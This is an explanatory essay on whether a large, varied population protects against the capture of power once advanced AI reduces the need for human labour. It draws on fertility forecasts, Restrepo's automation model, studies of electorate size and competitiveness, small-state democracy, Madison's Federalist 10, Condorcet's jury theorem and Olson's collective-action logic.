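# Does a large population guard against the capture of power in a world with advanced AI?

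## The argument and why population size is in question

One argument for keeping the human population large is political. Where many different people live together, anyone who wants lasting control has more rivals to beat and more people to win over, and a government that has won them over has a better claim to rule. If that is right, there is a reason to want many people around even in a world where artificial intelligence does most of the work. Nobody appears to have set this argument out whole in one place. Its parts come from political science, democratic theory, the economics of population and recent writing on AI and the concentration of power. Some of them are old: James Madison was already defending a large republic on related grounds in the 1780s. Put together, they run like this:

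1. A larger population contains more variety: more different interests, values, skills and loyalties.
2. Variety produces rivals, who want office for themselves, and objectors, who refuse to go along with whoever holds it.
3. Rivals and objectors make capture harder and rule more legitimate.
4. So there is a political reason to keep the population large, even when nobody needs its labour.

Capture means that a small group gains lasting control of institutions that ought to serve everyone. Its opposite is contestation, real competition for power in which those in office can lose it. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. Perceived legitimacy is citizens' belief that their government has this right, which most of them may hold even when the government lacks it.

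Each step needs its own kind of support. Whether rivals make capture harder is an empirical question and whether they make rule more legitimate is a moral one, so answering one does little to answer the other. A larger population is plausibly more varied, but it need not be, since a second hundred million people may resemble the first hundred million in every respect that matters to politics. Variety produces rivals only if people are also independent, meaning that no single cause moves everyone's judgements or loyalties at once. A million people who get their news from one source and their wages from one employer may behave like a much smaller number in a crisis. The conclusion also assumes, without stating it, that no easier safeguard, such as a better constitution, would do the same job.

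### Population size, variety and powerholders

"Many people" is easily confused with "many people with power". Population size is the number of people living in a political unit, whether or not they have any power. A powerholder is a person with a real share in deciding what a government or an advanced AI system does. A voter in a working democracy is a powerholder, though a minor one. Variety is also distinct, because people can differ in many ways without their differences affecting any decision. Moral diversity is narrower than variety and means the range of values among powerholders.

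A country can have a large, varied population and very few powerholders. In a hypothetical autocracy of a billion people, with dozens of languages and several religions, every adult votes and the same party always wins. The selectorate, everyone who has a formal part in choosing the ruler, runs to hundreds of millions. The winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, may be a few hundred generals and officials.

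A hypothetical democracy has half a million people, who are fairly alike in background and regularly vote governments out. It has perhaps a thousand times as many powerholders as the autocracy, with one two-thousandth of the population.

The last case is a highly diverse country of 300 million people in which AI systems run the tax office, the police and the army under the control of ten people. Elections may still take place. Doubling the population would not change the number of people in control. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a similar fictional future, in which a nine-seat council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the American tax base. Such an arrangement could also make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters.

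Far fewer people hold power than the size of the population suggests. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Not all of them are powerless, but most people alive today have little or no power.

### Falling birth rates

Population size is in question because the human population will probably not keep growing indefinitely. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), world fertility, the average number of births per woman, has fallen from 5 in 1950 to 2.24, and the United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. A population holds steady in the long run at about 2.1 births per woman, or somewhat more where many children die young.

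Newer estimates put the peak in world population earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think global fertility is likely below replacement as of 2026. They fitted a model to 236 countries since 1950 and found 219 with a downward fertility trend of their own and none levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does.

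*After the Spike* (2025), by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists who study population, is about what happens after the world's population peaks. The first chapter, which Literary Hub published as an extract, asks what would happen if the whole world settled at 1.6 children per pair of adults, the current American average. Each generation would then be four-fifths the size of the one before. After eight generations, about a sixth of the original number would remain (0.8 to the eighth power is 0.17). In the book's projection, the population falls from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. The "spike" is the shape this rise and fall makes on a chart of human numbers over thousands of years.

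Spears and Geruso acknowledge that the projection is conditional. They take the condition seriously because lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries with good enough statistics to tell since 1950, and none of those countries has returned to a level that would stabilise its population. In earlier technical work, *Long-term population projections* (2024), Spears, Vyas and colleagues also ran scenarios in which fertility recovers. The population's final size then depends on when the recovery starts. According to the book, each decade of delay makes that final size 8 percent smaller, so a century's delay would reduce it by more than half.

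Other forecasters expect a much slower decline. In *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, the campaign group Population Connection describes a study with a median projection of 10.4 billion people in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. That last figure is about four times the spike projection's for roughly the same date. Long-range forecasters mostly agree that the population will eventually fall, but how fast is very uncertain.

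The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), thinks a much smaller population would not be a problem. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, he starts from projections supplied by Spears, in which the population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. He compares this with the OECD countries of the later twentieth century, which made nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials, and whose combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also does a calculation for the United States. He starts with a high estimate of 400 million for its population, then adds 100 million people abroad who produce its imports and another 100 million who supply those producers. He concludes that these 600 million people could sustain modern industry and a steady flow of invention among themselves.

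Readers of the post objected that the population would age for decades as it fell to a billion, leaving fewer workers for each old person. Quiggin replied by counting people aged 25 to 70 as the working population, since most now train into their twenties and stay healthy past 65. A commenter named Mark Palko objected that many of the people most alarmed about birth rates expect technology to make the world unrecognisable within twenty years, yet project today's fertility two or three centuries ahead. This is a fair criticism of anyone who holds both views, and it also counts against Quiggin's own confidence about the year 2400.

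This concerns what a billion people could produce. Quiggin does not address whether they could hold off a would-be dictator. But the number of people may matter less than how power is distributed among them. A fall from ten billion people to one billion is a factor of ten, whereas the imaginary autocracy above has more people than the democracy but only about a thousandth as many powerholders. Even on the early date, the population peak is thirty years away and the steep decline comes after that, while 80,000 Hours reports that many people expect the leading AI projects to be running millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. If capture is a danger in the coming decades, depopulation will have had little time to make it worse.

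### What AI does to the economic case for more people

Most arguments for a larger population are about prosperity: more workers, more customers and more people to have ideas. Spears and Geruso give a chapter to the claim that progress comes from people. Economists were already disputing parts of this case on historical evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) summarises a study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott that compared countries since 1950. Where the birth rate was lower by one birth per hundred people, output per working-age adult was about 22 percent higher forty years later, and total output was no lower. Firms short of workers had bought or invented labour-saving machines.

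This does not quite show that having fewer people makes a country richer, because a shortage of young workers, rather than of people in general, pushed firms to automate. The researchers used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two. Countries that lost more soldiers, mostly young men, later had higher output per person, while those that lost more civilians had lower output per person.

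Advanced AI would go further, because it could remove the need for workers altogether. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power. He proves that the computers end up doing all the work on which growth depends, though they may leave some of the rest to people. Wages stay above zero, because using a person saves computing power that has other uses. Labour's share of national income, however, can be no larger than

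H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything people's skills can do, and Q is the total computing power available. As Q grows without limit, the share goes to zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so that several billion people come to at most about 10²⁸, and he cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10⁵⁴. On the same figures today's computers manage about 10²¹, well short of humanity's combined total, so the result describes a destination and gives no date of arrival. If AI can also do the scientific work, growth may continue while the population shrinks, which cuts directly against the claim that progress needs people.

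Spears's reply, from an interview with James Pethokoukis, is that many past technologies made human work more valuable, and that if AI does the same, each missing person is a bigger loss. He is right as long as AI complements people, and the economic case for a large population then gets stronger. Restrepo's model covers what happens once AI can replace them. A government might then come to resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work.

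Something similar happened to horses in the United States, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines took over transport and farm work. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, takes these figures from the economist Wassily Leontief and draws a political lesson from them. A horse is strong, but "its social power is zero", so the slaughter caused almost no disturbance. This example is a problem for the argument from population size, because a larger population has more power only if its individual members have some, and 21 million horses had no more say in what happened to them than 3 million would have had.

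Turchin does not think the comparison with horses fully holds for people. The closest human parallel he gives is American men without college degrees, whose wages have stagnated since the late 1970s and whose life expectancy has more recently fallen. They did worse than other groups but far better than the horses, and they could vote. But he doubts that discontent achieves much by itself. In his reading of history, the masses do not make revolutions until breakaway members of the elite, whom he calls counter-elites, organise them. He expects AI to create many counter-elites by taking work from graduates, especially young lawyers, who already outnumbered the jobs available. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand by 2010.

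So the comparison with horses fails in this respect, because people can vote, organise and find leaders, and they don't immediately lose those abilities when employers stop needing them. It is harder to say whether those abilities would remain effective once rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation, and the comparison doesn't help answer that.

### Three things the argument can mean

"Keep the population large" could be a warning against letting it shrink. This reading is closest to the debate about birth rates, and Spears and Geruso would partly support it. They want the population to stabilise eventually, but say that science cannot identify the ideal size. Anyone adding the political argument to theirs would have to show that power is easier to capture in a population that stabilises at, say, three billion than in one that stabilises at eight billion.

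It could also mean that nobody should shut out the people who already exist. A government or company that no longer needs most people's labour might let them lose their vote, their place in the army and civil service, or their access to the best AI systems, and the population would be as large as before. This reading concerns how many living people are powerholders, so it needs no forecast of fertility. Almost six billion people lack free and fair elections, so the number of powerholders could grow a great deal without any extra births.

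The most demanding reading is that the world should add more people for the sake of political safety. On this reading, each new person has to add protection beyond what the billions already alive provide, and has to grow up before adding any. The means also matter. Spears and Geruso insist that whether to have children must remain a free choice. A state that pressured its citizens to have larger families to guard against tyranny would be taking control of one of their most private decisions.

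## Larger electorates and competition for office

If more people produce more rivals, office should be harder to hold where there are more voters. Gerring, Palmer and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Demography and Democracy*, using election results from the late eighteenth century to 2013. They found that, on average, the larger the electorate, the smaller the leading party's share of the vote. An electorate is everyone eligible to vote in a district, which can be any area that elects somebody, from a small town choosing its council to a country choosing its legislature. In a working democracy, the size of the electorate is therefore the number of powerholders, and it can change while population size stays the same.

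### Why size might matter

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of voters and elect one member each. In one, 75 percent of voters support Party A and 25 percent support Party B. In the other, the figures are reversed, so neither seat is in doubt. If the districts merge and everybody votes as before, the parties tie at 50 percent each.

Gerring and colleagues measure competitiveness as 100 minus the largest party's percentage of the vote. Suppose two districts of equal size merge. If Party A led one by 75–25 and Party B led the other by 75–25, each old district scores 25 and the merged one scores 50. If Party A led both, by 75–25 and 65–35, the merged district scores 30, the average of 25 and 35. Gerring and colleagues prove that such a merger never produces a score below the average of the old districts. The leading party's vote share in the merged district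 is its average share across the old ones, and it can't exceed the average share of the local leaders, because each local leader did at least as well in its own district.

So a merger makes politics more competitive only if the two districts lean toward different parties. Adding a district that votes like the first doesn't make the seat more competitive, however many people live there. The merger in the example makes the seat competitive by moving a boundary, without adding any people. The drawback is that one party then holds the only seat, whereas each party held one of two before the merger, though the winner could easily lose the seat at the next election.

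Gerring and colleagues give three reasons why voters and politicians may also behave differently in large districts. One is that large districts have more potential challengers. A sitting politician has a known name, money, staff and jobs to hand out, so it takes a strong opponent to beat them. If people with the skills, funds and ambition for a serious campaign are equally common everywhere, a district with ten times the population has about ten times as many of them, and a very small district may have none.

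Large districts are also more mixed. Neighbours tend to depend on the same local economy and feel pressure to conform, and people who move often choose places where others resemble them. The more of these neighbourhoods a district includes, the harder it is for one party to represent everyone, and the more disagreements its opponents can exploit. A small district may have only one or two important organisations, which are likely to be on close terms with whoever is in office. The many businesses, unions, religious bodies and news outlets in a large district are harder to keep on one side.

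The last reason is that ties between politicians and voters become less personal as electorates grow. With few voters, a politician can know many of them, do them favours and even buy their votes. This is impractical with hundreds of thousands. Vote buying was common in the "rotten boroughs" of nineteenth-century England, which had tiny electorates, and less common in the more populous boroughs.

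The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1958 that large electorates might instead protect incumbents, because an opposition has to reach more people and so needs more money and better organisation. *Size and local democracy*, an article on city politics, likewise lists paid media, fundraising and professional advice among candidates' needs in larger constituencies. Gerring and colleagues reply that incumbents face higher costs too, and that the effect depends on the balance between the two sides. This seems right where both sides fund their own campaigns, but it is less convincing where the incumbent can campaign with public money or controls the broadcasters.

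### What the election results show

The data cover 88 countries, 2,344 elections, 79,658 districts and more than 400,000 contests, a contest being one district's race for a particular office. The United States and Britain supply over two-thirds of the observations, but the result does not depend on them. In the main analysis, Gerring and colleagues compare each district with itself as its electorate changes over the years, and allow for the voting system and for general trends over time. They estimate that

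competitiveness = 3.022 × ln(electorate) + other factors

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, what matters is the multiple by which the electorate changes, and the number of voters added is unimportant in itself. A tenfold increase raises competitiveness by about 7 points (3.022 × 2.303), so a party with 60 percent of the vote among 10,000 voters could expect around 53 percent among 100,000. Halving the electorate lowers competitiveness by about 2 points. Gerring and colleagues' own reading of their graph, which they drew from a slightly simpler version of the model, is more generous, at just under 10 percent for each tenfold step.

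These figures are based on the assumption that shrinking an electorate reverses the effect of enlarging it. When the researchers estimated the two separately, the coefficient was 3.5 for growth but only 0.7 for shrinkage, and the evidence that shrinkage has any effect was weak. On that estimate, halving an electorate leads to a loss of about half a point. The researchers suggest that the effect of growth may be slightly harder to reverse than to produce, perhaps because parties that have organised do not disband when some of their voters leave. This offers only limited reassurance about the political effects of depopulation, because redrawing a boundary is very different from a century of low birth rates, which also makes the electorate older.

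Growing districts often also become richer and more urban, so it is hard to be sure that size is what makes their elections more competitive. Sweden provides a better test because local politicians there had little say in whether their electorates grew. The government planned to merge 1,031 municipalities into 282 larger ones that could run an expanding welfare state. By 1969 fewer than a tenth of the mergers had happened voluntarily, so the government forced the rest through. The average electorate rose from 5,934 in 1966 to 20,455 in 1973, and the estimated coefficient of 2.2 implies that growth on this scale made elections a little under 3 points more competitive. The coefficient for British councils is 2.8. Gerring and colleagues attribute the difference to the Social Democrats' lead in most Swedish municipalities at the time, which meant that merging them did little to even out the vote.

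To check whether the arithmetic of mergers fully explained the pattern, they used results from American precincts, the smallest areas for which officials report votes. On a single day, the people of one precinct may help to elect a state legislator, a member of Congress, a governor and a president, each from a district of a different size. Since the voters are the same, the precinct's competitiveness score can differ between these contests only if some people split their votes between parties. In the same precinct, a state senate race was on average 1.3 percent more competitive than a state house race, a US House race was 1.9 percent more competitive than a state senate race, and a race for governor or the US Senate was 2.8 percent more competitive than one for the US House. These differences are small, and size may not account for all of them. A race for governor attracts more money and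 attention than one for the state legislature partly because a governor has more power.

Extending the right to vote enlarges the electorate without enlarging the population. Gerring and colleagues examined eight reforms that gave women the vote separately from men and twenty that lowered the voting age. From one election to the next, competitiveness rose by 2.2 points with women's suffrage and by 1.3 points with the lower voting age. Existing residents gained a share of power through the vote, and the leading parties lost some of their hold.

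The second of these increases is surprisingly large. Lowering the voting age from 21 to 18 adds perhaps 6 percent to an electorate, and the main estimate implies that this would produce a rise of only about 0.2 points. Either young people voted very differently from their elders, or other things were changing at the same elections. If young people did vote very differently, the makeup of a group of new voters matters a good deal more than its size.

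### Why the effect fades as numbers grow

Adding 10,000 voters raises expected competitiveness by about 2 points in a district of 10,000, but by only 0.03 points in a district of a million. Each new voter adds roughly 3.022/N points, where N is the number of existing voters, so the effect becomes very small well before N reaches the electorate of a large country.

If the whole world were a single district with eight billion voters, raising competitiveness by one point would take another 3.1 billion people. The decline that Spears and Geruso project, from ten billion people to two billion over three centuries, would lower competitiveness by about 5 points on the main estimate and about 1 point on the separate estimate for shrinkage.

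Neither number is very reliable. The relationship is fairly steady for electorates of about 250 voters to 5 million, but the data beyond that are sparse, and Gerring and colleagues warn against projecting further. The logarithmic pattern also cannot hold indefinitely, because a logarithm rises without limit while competitiveness cannot exceed 100, or 50 where there are only two parties. Even if the pattern continues, it gives very little support to the most demanding version of the argument, that the world should add more people for political safety.

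A more basic difficulty is that nobody holds an election with billions of voters. A larger population makes districts larger only if lawmakers don't add seats in proportion. Britain has about 68,000 constituents for each member of parliament and India about 2.2 million. Average competitiveness is around 39 in British districts and 51 in Indian ones, a gap of 12 points, while the main estimate would predict 10 or 11. Gerring and colleagues rightly say that the two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much. They also compare Sweden and Finland, which are more alike. Swedish districts averaged about 38,000 people and scored 55, while Finnish districts averaged 157,000 and scored 60.

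By the same estimate, cutting the House of Commons from 650 members to 65 would make Britain's districts about 7 points more competitive, as much as if the population grew tenfold and the number of seats stayed the same. Few people would see this cut as a safeguard against capture, because although each seat would be harder to win, a group seeking control of the chamber would need to win over only 33 members instead of 326.

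### The case for small communities

For most of history, political thinkers usually held that popular government needed a small community. *Politics and democracy in microstates* (Veenendaal, 2013) traces this view from ancient Greece to the present. Plato's ideal was 5,040 citizens, or about 50,000 people including their households. Aristotle thought that citizens had to know each other's characters to choose officials well. Rousseau added that each person's influence falls as the number of citizens rises, which he considered a loss of freedom.

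Gerring and colleagues count *Size and Democracy* (1973), by the American political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte, among the modern statements of this view. By Veenendaal's account, Dahl and Tufte's conclusions were more mixed. Dissent is harder in a small community, because anyone who opposes the majority has trouble finding allies, but taking part is less worthwhile in a large one, because leaders cannot hear everybody and one person's efforts make less difference. They found no size that was best on both counts. Like Gerring and colleagues, they did find that larger units tended to have more competition, in their case among Swedish and Dutch municipalities and Swiss cantons.

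In a later lecture, *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984), Dahl suggested gauging how severely size limits participation by multiplying the number of messages citizens might send their representatives by the time each one takes. If every constituent had five minutes a year, a British member of parliament with 68,000 constituents would need nearly 5,700 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. An Indian member would need more than ninety years. Dahl pointed out that electronic communication can remove the problem of distance but not the shortage of time.

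He also saw that large scale had made organised political opposition possible. Democratic Athens had a citizens' assembly but no organised political parties, and the idea that citizens might properly form associations to compete for power was alien to the classical republics. An objector in a small city-state might know every official but have no party to join. In large nation states, people came to accept conflict as a normal part of politics, and organised opposition became legitimate.

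The evidence is now fairly clear that people in larger communities participate less in politics. In the chapter *Participation* of *Population and Politics* (2020), a book that combines earlier research with their own analyses and field research in small states, Gerring and Veenendaal report that virtually all studies find this pattern, other things being equal. It applies to voting and to efficacy, a person's sense of being able to influence politics. Dahl and Tufte had found no such pattern between countries, but they had data on only a few. Carsten Anckar, a political scientist at Åbo Akademi in Finland who reviewed the book in 2020, considers the result unambiguous because it appears at every level from the individual to the state.

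Gerring and colleagues cite *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011) as evidence that political efficacy falls as population rises. The paper studies a large municipal reform that changed the size of people's communities without their having to move, which avoids the problem that people who enjoy politics may move to places where they can take part. Trust in politicians is also lower in larger communities, as Gerring and Veenendaal show in the chapter *Representativeness* (2020).

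A larger electorate can have more participants even when its participation rate is lower. If turnout is 80 percent in a town of 1,000 adults and 60 percent in a city of 100,000, the town has 800 voters and the city has 60,000. A would-be ruler of the city therefore faces far more active citizens. But each has less reason to think that resisting will make a difference, and acting together is harder because they are mostly strangers. In *How Scale Matters* (2020), the book's conclusion, Gerring and Veenendaal describe a trade-off between participatory and competitive forms of popular rule. Relying on population size as a safeguard means relying on the competitive form and accepting some loss of the participatory one.

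### Are small states more democratic?

Comparisons between whole countries seem at first to go against the argument. Veenendaal reports figures from Dana Ott's *Small Is Democratic* (2000), which used ratings of political rights and civil liberties around the world by Freedom House, an American organisation. Ott's main criterion for a small state was a population under 1.5 million.

| Year | Small states rated "Free" | Large states rated "Free" |
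|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 47.7% | 27.0% |
| 1983 | 44.4% | 27.3% |
| 1993 | 67.4% | 28.7% |

The difference remained when she allowed for income per person. If a large population guarded against capture, one would expect the opposite.

Erk and Veenendaal (2014), in *Is Small Really Beautiful?*, argue that the link between smallness and democracy is an illusion, at least for microstates (the dozen or so countries with fewer than 100,000 citizens). In their view, every study that found the link relied on Freedom House, whose ratings give too much weight to formal institutions. A microstate may hold proper elections while a few people dominate it through family ties, jobs and favours. Earlier research on small societies makes this plausible. Government there tends to reach into every part of life, and people who depend on it for work or contracts are poorly placed to oppose it.

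Ott's own fieldwork in the Gambia, whose population is well above the microstate limit, supports the same conclusion. She found a weak opposition and a party that had governed since independence and used state resources in its campaigns. The government owned the only newspaper of any importance. The country then had a military coup in 1994. Veenendaal remarks that Ott's case studies could equally support the claim that smallness harms democracy.

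Informal domination also exists in large countries, so this objection explains the pattern only if Freedom House misses more of it in small ones. That is plausible for a country where most of the elite are related to each other, but less obvious for the many states in Ott's group that have several hundred thousand people or more.

In *Other Outcomes* (2020), Gerring and Veenendaal try several measures of democracy and find no overall relationship between population and regime type once they account for whether a country is an island. Islands tend to be more democratic than mainland states, and many small states are islands, so the apparent effect of smallness may be an effect of geography. Anckar notes that the finding contradicts most earlier research. He also objects that the book leaves out land area, which may be more strongly connected with democracy than population is. He concludes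 that the question is still unsettled after 2,500 years.

Results of this kind also depend on which countries researchers include. Samuel Huntington, who described a "third wave" of democratisation after 1974, left out countries with fewer than a million people. Based on Freedom House's ratings, Democratic Audit's *Democracy in small states* (2018) counts 36 countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990 if these small countries are excluded, and 56 if they are included.

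The national evidence on competition is more favorable to large populations. Gerring and Veenendaal report in *Contestation* (2020) that most studies, including their own, find more electoral competition in larger communities. In *Institutionalized Succession* (2020), they report that leaders of larger countries spend less time in office and that monarchs are much more likely to rule small countries. They reason that a larger society is less united and contains more people who can block the ruler. In *Concentration* (2020), they argue that population also affects how widely authority is dispersed.

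The figures on monarchs and time in office may partly reflect a tendency of small states to keep whatever system they already have. Jugl, who studies how population size affects regime survival, argues that small states' feeling of vulnerability, close social ties and centralised institutions can stabilise authoritarian monarchies as well as democracies. If so, a small democracy would be fairly safe from capture, but a small autocracy would be hard to liberalise.

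Larger electorates can have closer elections even though larger countries are no more likely to be democracies, because the district study covers only places where more than one party may compete. Where the law allows only one party, competitiveness is zero however many people vote, and large autocracies do exist. Within its scope, the study offers some support for the argument. In countries that hold multiparty elections but are not full democracies, the coefficient is 3.3, compared with 2.1 for all countries when Gerring and colleagues use the same method. Size therefore seems to matter more where elections are less fair. But this effect depends on the government letting its opponents stand, and the number of voters does not explain why it does.

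## Size, variety and the chance that one faction prevails

Competition for office does not protect people from a majority that wants to oppress them. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a country's size could help protect them. The newspaper essay urged New Yorkers to support the constitution and the stronger union it would create.

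### Madison's argument

Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the lasting interests of the community. He considered two ways to stop factions from forming. A government could abolish liberty, which he thought would do more harm than factions do. Or it could give all citizens the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible because people who are free to think will disagree, and they own different amounts and kinds of property. Since factions will always form, he looked for a way to limit the harm they do.

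He dealt with minority factions in a sentence or two. They can disrupt a government, but the majority will defeat them "by regular vote". A majority faction worried him more, because popular government gives it the power to do what it wants. This is where size comes in:

1. A larger society contains more parties and interests.
2. With more of them, it is less likely that a majority will share a motive for violating other people's rights.
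3. If a majority does share such a motive, its members will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together.
4. People who know that their purpose is unjust distrust each other, and the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need.

A religious sect might turn into a political faction in one part of the country, but the variety of sects elsewhere would protect the national government.

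Madison also expected large districts to offer a better choice of candidates and to make corrupt campaigning harder, and the 2015 district study examined both claims. But he thought that a legislature needs a certain number of members to guard against "the cabals of a few", however small the republic. A constitution can set this minimum number of powerholders without any change in population size.

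Honest people also find it hard to act together, since citizens who want to remove a tyrant have to find out how many others agree with them. Madison's point about distrust partly answers this, because people with a just aim can discuss it openly, but only where open discussion is safe. Under a dictatorship, the ruler's supporters can meet in public while opponents have to talk in secret.

Distrust is a serious obstacle for any plot that needs many people. If each member has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away, a plot of ten has a 90 percent chance of staying secret, a plot of 100 has a 37 percent chance and a plot of 300 has a 5 percent chance. These odds depend on how many accomplices the plot needs, so a plot that needs only ten is as likely to stay secret in a large country as in a small one.

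The larger problem is that those who capture power are usually a minority. Madison's only safeguard against minorities is the vote, which fails if a small group can ignore or rig it. His argument from size is therefore mainly about a different danger, that a majority will oppress other citizens. It still applies to capture when a would-be ruler needs majority support to get started.

### The chance of an oppressive majority

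A short calculation shows when Madison's second step holds. Suppose that a society consists of n groups of equal size, that n is odd, and that each group has probability p of sharing some oppressive aim. Suppose also that the groups are independent. The probability that a majority of them share the aim is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups out of n. With three groups and p = 0.4, the chance that exactly two share the aim is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.288, and the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or 0.064. Together they make about 35 percent.

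| Number of groups | Each has a 40% chance | Each has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

If each group is more likely than not to reject an oppressive aim, Madison is right that a large country guards against oppression. But if each is more likely than not to share the aim, as with a prejudice that most communities hold, adding groups makes oppression more likely.

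The calculation also includes only groups that have a say in government. Enslaved Americans were a large part of the population in 1787 but had no vote, and the variety of interests among voters did not protect them from another 78 years of slavery.

Since n is the number of groups, three groups of ten million people give the same 35 percent as three groups of one million. The benefit of adding groups also shrinks quickly, and once a society has about a hundred independent groups, adding more can lower the risk by only two percentage points.

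### Condorcet's theorem and the cost of correlation

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the same calculation two years before Madison's essay, for a different purpose. His jury theorem concerns people voting on a question that has a right answer. If p is each voter's chance of being right, the formula gives the chance that the majority is right. When each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,001 about 98 percent. When each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority in the larger group is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

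This argument for large numbers depends on voters judging independently, and quite small departures from independence destroy it. Suppose that all 10,001 voters follow the same news. Half the time the news is accurate and each voter has a 56 percent chance of being right. The other half it is misleading and the chance is 46 percent. Each voter's average chance is still 51 percent. But the majority is almost always right when the news is accurate and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right only about 50 percent of the time, slightly less often than one voter chosen at random.

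The correlation between any two of these voters is only 0.01, where 0 means their judgements are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. That is too small to notice by comparing two of them.

The same thing can happen with factions. Suppose each group has a 20 percent chance of sharing the oppressive aim in calm years and a 60 percent chance in crisis years, and that calm and crisis years are equally common. The average is still 40 percent. The chance that a majority shares the aim is now 38 percent with three groups, 38 percent with eleven and 49 percent with 101. Adding groups no longer reduces the risk, and adding many increases it.

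Statisticians express the general point as an effective number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the actual number and r is the correlation between any two of them. The average opinion of the whole group then varies as much as it would among that many independent people. However large n becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.01, ten billion people are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and so are one billion. A fall in population by nine-tenths would change almost nothing, whereas halving the correlation would double the effective number.

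### Population and dispersed authority

Some evidence suggests that more populous countries spread authority more widely. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, found this pattern across a wide variety of measures when they compared most of the world's sovereign states, with data going back to the nineteenth century. Authority can be dispersed through, for example, a federal system, a second legislative chamber, local control of revenue, or courts that can overrule a president.

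Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger propose two mechanisms. First, people in a large country want different things, so a central government finds it hard to govern them all, and regions demand control of their own affairs. Second, trust is lower in larger communities, so people there want firm limits on what the central government can do. Madison also relied on distrust, but he expected it to divide plotters rather than to make ordinary citizens insist on safeguards.

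They suggest that the relationship may be a "law" of politics. That seems too strong for a comparison between countries, which also differ in area, terrain and colonial history. Power can also be formally dispersed and still be captured. The Soviet Union was a federation with a two-chamber legislature and more than 280 million people in the late 1980s, but one party controlled every part of it for most of its history.

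Evidence from earlier societies points weakly in the opposite direction. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, studied 40 cases from 31 premodern political units in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Specialists on each place used ruins and texts to assess 27 indicators, such as whether there was a central palace, whether rulers inherited office and whether ordinary people had open spaces to gather in. The indicators add up to an autocracy index from 0 to 6, with up to four points for concentrated power and up to two for excluding citizens.

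Population, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the index, and larger societies were slightly more autocratic. The way rulers paid for government accounted for 54 percent. Rulers tended to be more autocratic when their income came from sources they could control without taxing the local population, such as mines, slave estates and long-distance trade routes. Those who relied on local taxes and labour had to bargain with the people who provided them. A large society could still have shared government. Monte Albán, a city in what is now Mexico, was governed relatively collectively for more than a thousand years.

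Even the weak link with population may partly come from the way the index is built. Two of its indicators divide an area by a number of people. Under one, a society counts as more autocratic if it had less than one square metre of council space per inhabitant, so a society of 100,000 people would need ten hectares of council halls to meet the standard. The other applies a similar test to public squares. The two normally contribute at most 0.4 points out of six, but the effect is small enough that they could explain part of it.

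The result on finance also has limits. Feinman and colleagues tested one factor at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of finance from that of inequality and other factors that correlated with it. Their sample reflects what the researchers happened to know about, and seven of the 40 cases are different periods of Rome. Feinman's summary for general readers, *Scale Raises the Ceiling, but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (Human Bridges, 2026), says that larger societies have a higher maximum degree of centralisation, but fitting a line through 40 cases does not test for a maximum.

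The ancient and modern findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. An emperor who cannot run distant provinces himself may hand authority to governors without giving farmers any say. His empire would have dispersed authority by one study's measure and still get a high autocracy score in the other. If the archaeological result is roughly right, how much a ruler needs his subjects matters more than how many he has. The theory of rentier states is based on the same idea.

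### Small groups organise more easily

Madison assumed that a majority would defeat a minority faction by outvoting it. Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave a reason to doubt this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group pursues something that all its members will enjoy whether or not they helped, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem is worse in large groups, where each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and makes less difference to the outcome.

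Suppose a subsidy takes $2 a year from each of 100 million taxpayers and gives $10 million each to 20 firms. Every firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any taxpayer will spend a day fighting over $2. If the population doubles and the subsidy stays the same, each taxpayer loses only $1 and has even less reason to object, while the firms' incentive is unchanged. By this reasoning, a larger population can make it easier for a small group to get its way.

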